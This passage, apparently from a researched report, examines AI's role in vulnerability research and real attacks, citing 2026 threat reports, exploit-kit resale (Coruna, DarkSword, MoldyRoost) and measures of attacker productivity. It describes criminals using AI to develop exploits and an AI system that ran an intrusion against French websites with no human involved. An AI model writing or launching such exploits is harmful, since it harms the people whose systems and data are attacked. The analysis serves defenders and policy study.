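The Chrome team also wants to make whole groups of bugs useless to attackers. One planned mitigation aims to neutralise up to 90 percent of use-after-free bugs on the main thread of the graphics process. In these bugs, a program keeps using memory it has already released. Calif's exploit ended in that process, so the same route may be harder for later teams.

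Fixes should also reach users sooner. Google is testing two security releases a week and developing a way to replace parts of the browser without a restart. Google's Project Zero will shorten the time it gives vendors before it publishes a bug, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

Google's searches could help professionals using AI stay ahead of AI working alone for a while, if the bugs that survive are the ones that need human insight. The searches could also favour whoever can afford the most computing. The Chrome team runs its models over the code repeatedly because each pass can find something new, and an attacker with a large budget can do the same.

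### AI in real attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, published three relevant reports in 2026. They show attackers using AI heavily, but mostly against easier targets than browsers and phones.

#### May: a zero-day with tidy comments

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says attackers use AI as an "expert-level force multiplier" in vulnerability research. Its examples from state groups fit the case of human developers assisted by AI fairly well. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google's analysts think this gave the group a larger arsenal than it could have managed otherwise. Other hackers experimented with a Claude add-on of over 85,000 old vulnerability reports, meant to make the model analyse code as an experienced researcher would.

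The report also describes the first zero-day exploit that the analysts believe an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. It bypassed the second login step in a web-based administration tool, but only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. Like Tsai's, it was a logic bug, though far from a full exploit chain.

The analysts recognised AI's contribution from the code's many explanatory comments, textbook-like layout and invented severity score. A careful professional would remove all of these before selling an exploit.

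#### September: more n-days than zero-days

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but that attackers exploited only 0.23 percent of those disclosed in 2026. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

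Most of the growth came from n-days. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the monthly average for all exploited vulnerabilities rose from 10.5 to 18, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11. By subtraction, n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, roughly 60 percent of the increase. The analysts think AI may be making it easier to turn patches into exploits, which would fit what Xiao and colleagues found in their tests.

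August had 22 exploited zero-days. If the average of 11 includes August, the other seven months averaged about 9.5, barely more than in 2025. The August figure could be chance or the start of a rise in zero-day attacks, but the count doesn't show how many of the 22 belonged to browser or phone chains, or whether AI helped with any of them.

Google's analysts also call confirmed attacks on AI-discovered bugs an early sign, not an established trend. In their main example, Hacktron's AI agent, used by defenders, found a serious flaw in a BeyondTrust remote-access product. After the flaw was disclosed, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days and five more within a week.

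#### November: no human in the loop

In November, Google analysts reported what they believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the system watched for patches to popular software, worked out what each one fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit, with no human involved in the intrusion. The stolen data suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The tools were noisy and left plenty of evidence.

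This attack is evidence for AI working alone, and it happened in the real world, where there is little evidence for professionals using AI. But it doesn't show that AI alone will reach full exploit chains first. Using a recent patch to exploit a website is much easier than getting from a web page to a phone's kernel. Attackers can also profit from a noisy attack that fails on most sites, while a spyware customer with one target needs an attack that is quiet and reliable.

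#### Has anyone linked a full chain to AI?

No public report appears to tie a browser or phone exploit chain from a real attack to professionals using AI. This is only weak evidence that no such chain has been used. If investigators had captured ten of them and had a 5 percent chance of recognising AI's part in each, there would still be a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that they had recognised none. The real chance of recognising AI's part may be below 5 percent, since AI can help choose a bug or arrange memory without leaving any trace in the finished exploit.

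### How iPhone chains spread

The advanced chains that investigators captured in 2025 and 2026 are more useful for showing what happens after a professional team finishes its work. Coruna is an exploit kit, a package that checks which version of iOS a phone runs and then launches the matching chain. It contains 23 exploits in five chains, for iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, retrace its path from Google's findings:

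- In February 2025, a surveillance vendor's customer was using it.
- That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians.
- By the end of the year, a criminal group in China had put it on a large set of fake finance websites.

Google's analysts concluded that there was "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". AI probably had little to do with building this kit. The newest iOS version it attacks dates from December 2023, when models were far from able to write such exploits.

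DarkSword, the iPhone chain mentioned earlier, is newer and uses six vulnerabilities against iOS 18.4 to 18.7. ForkLog reports that the same Russian group and customers of a Turkish surveillance vendor used it, and that it leaked onto GitHub in March 2026.

Roshan and Stein, of the advertising-security company Confiant, then found both families of exploits in an operation they call MoldyRoost. The attackers buy online adverts and target the iPhones of people who tap on them. Loading the page is enough to infect a vulnerable phone, and the attackers take photos, messages, passwords and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Between 12 May and 17 November 2026, Roshan and Stein linked MoldyRoost to more than 480 advertising domains and found targets in over 47 countries.

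MoldyRoost's operators used two exploit kits built by others, Coruna and DarkSword. They added the adverts, the disguised web pages, and software that chose a kit for each phone and recorded which campaign had brought in each stolen wallet. This took more skill in advertising and fraud than in exploit development. If AI lets a few professional teams build more chains, groups far outside those teams' customer lists may eventually use them to attack people.

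The operation might include newer exploit work. Its leaked code refers to another kit, GhostWave, for iPhones already patched against DarkSword, and names a file meant for iOS 26.3. That file was missing from the leak, so outsiders can't tell from the leak whether the exploit exists or works. AI would be well suited to updating an old chain for new versions, but no public evidence connects AI to GhostWave.

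### What public records could reveal

Several kinds of record would probably change if professional teams became much more productive, though each could also change for other reasons:

| Record | Possible sign of higher output | Another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty awards | The same teams submit more complete chains each year | Larger rewards attract work that teams would have sold |
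| Hacking contests | Established teams enter more targets successfully | Rules or prizes change |
| Captured chains | More chains that share no vulnerabilities | Investigators get better at catching them |
| Broker price lists | Offers fall while defences get stronger | Customers have less money, or brokers have enough stock |
| Court and sanctions files | Sellers deliver more exploits per year | Prosecutors choose unusual cases |

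Counting attacks would be misleading because many groups can use the same chain. At least three used Coruna, for example. Counting exploits published online would be worse. After two PHP vulnerabilities were patched on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated.

The most useful measure might be how quickly a spyware vendor recovers after a patch breaks its exploit chain. Investigators who can recognise the vendor's spyware can record how long it takes to reappear through a new chain. If the typical gap shrank from six months to three weeks, that would be strong evidence of faster development or a larger stock of spare stages, but it wouldn't show which, or whether AI was responsible.

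Even captured chains become public late. Reports on DarkSword and Coruna both appeared in March 2026, four months after investigators first saw DarkSword in use and 13 months after they first saw Coruna. With similar delays, a chain that attackers first used in August 2026 would become public between December 2026 and September 2027. Google Threat Intelligence Group also revises its yearly counts as it discovers past incidents, so the figures for 2026 may keep changing long after the year ends.

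Much of the work would never appear in these records, because vendors don't publish the hours they spend, the chains they abandon or the models they use. A vendor that used AI to double its stock of spare stages might sell no more chains than before, but its customers would lose access less often.
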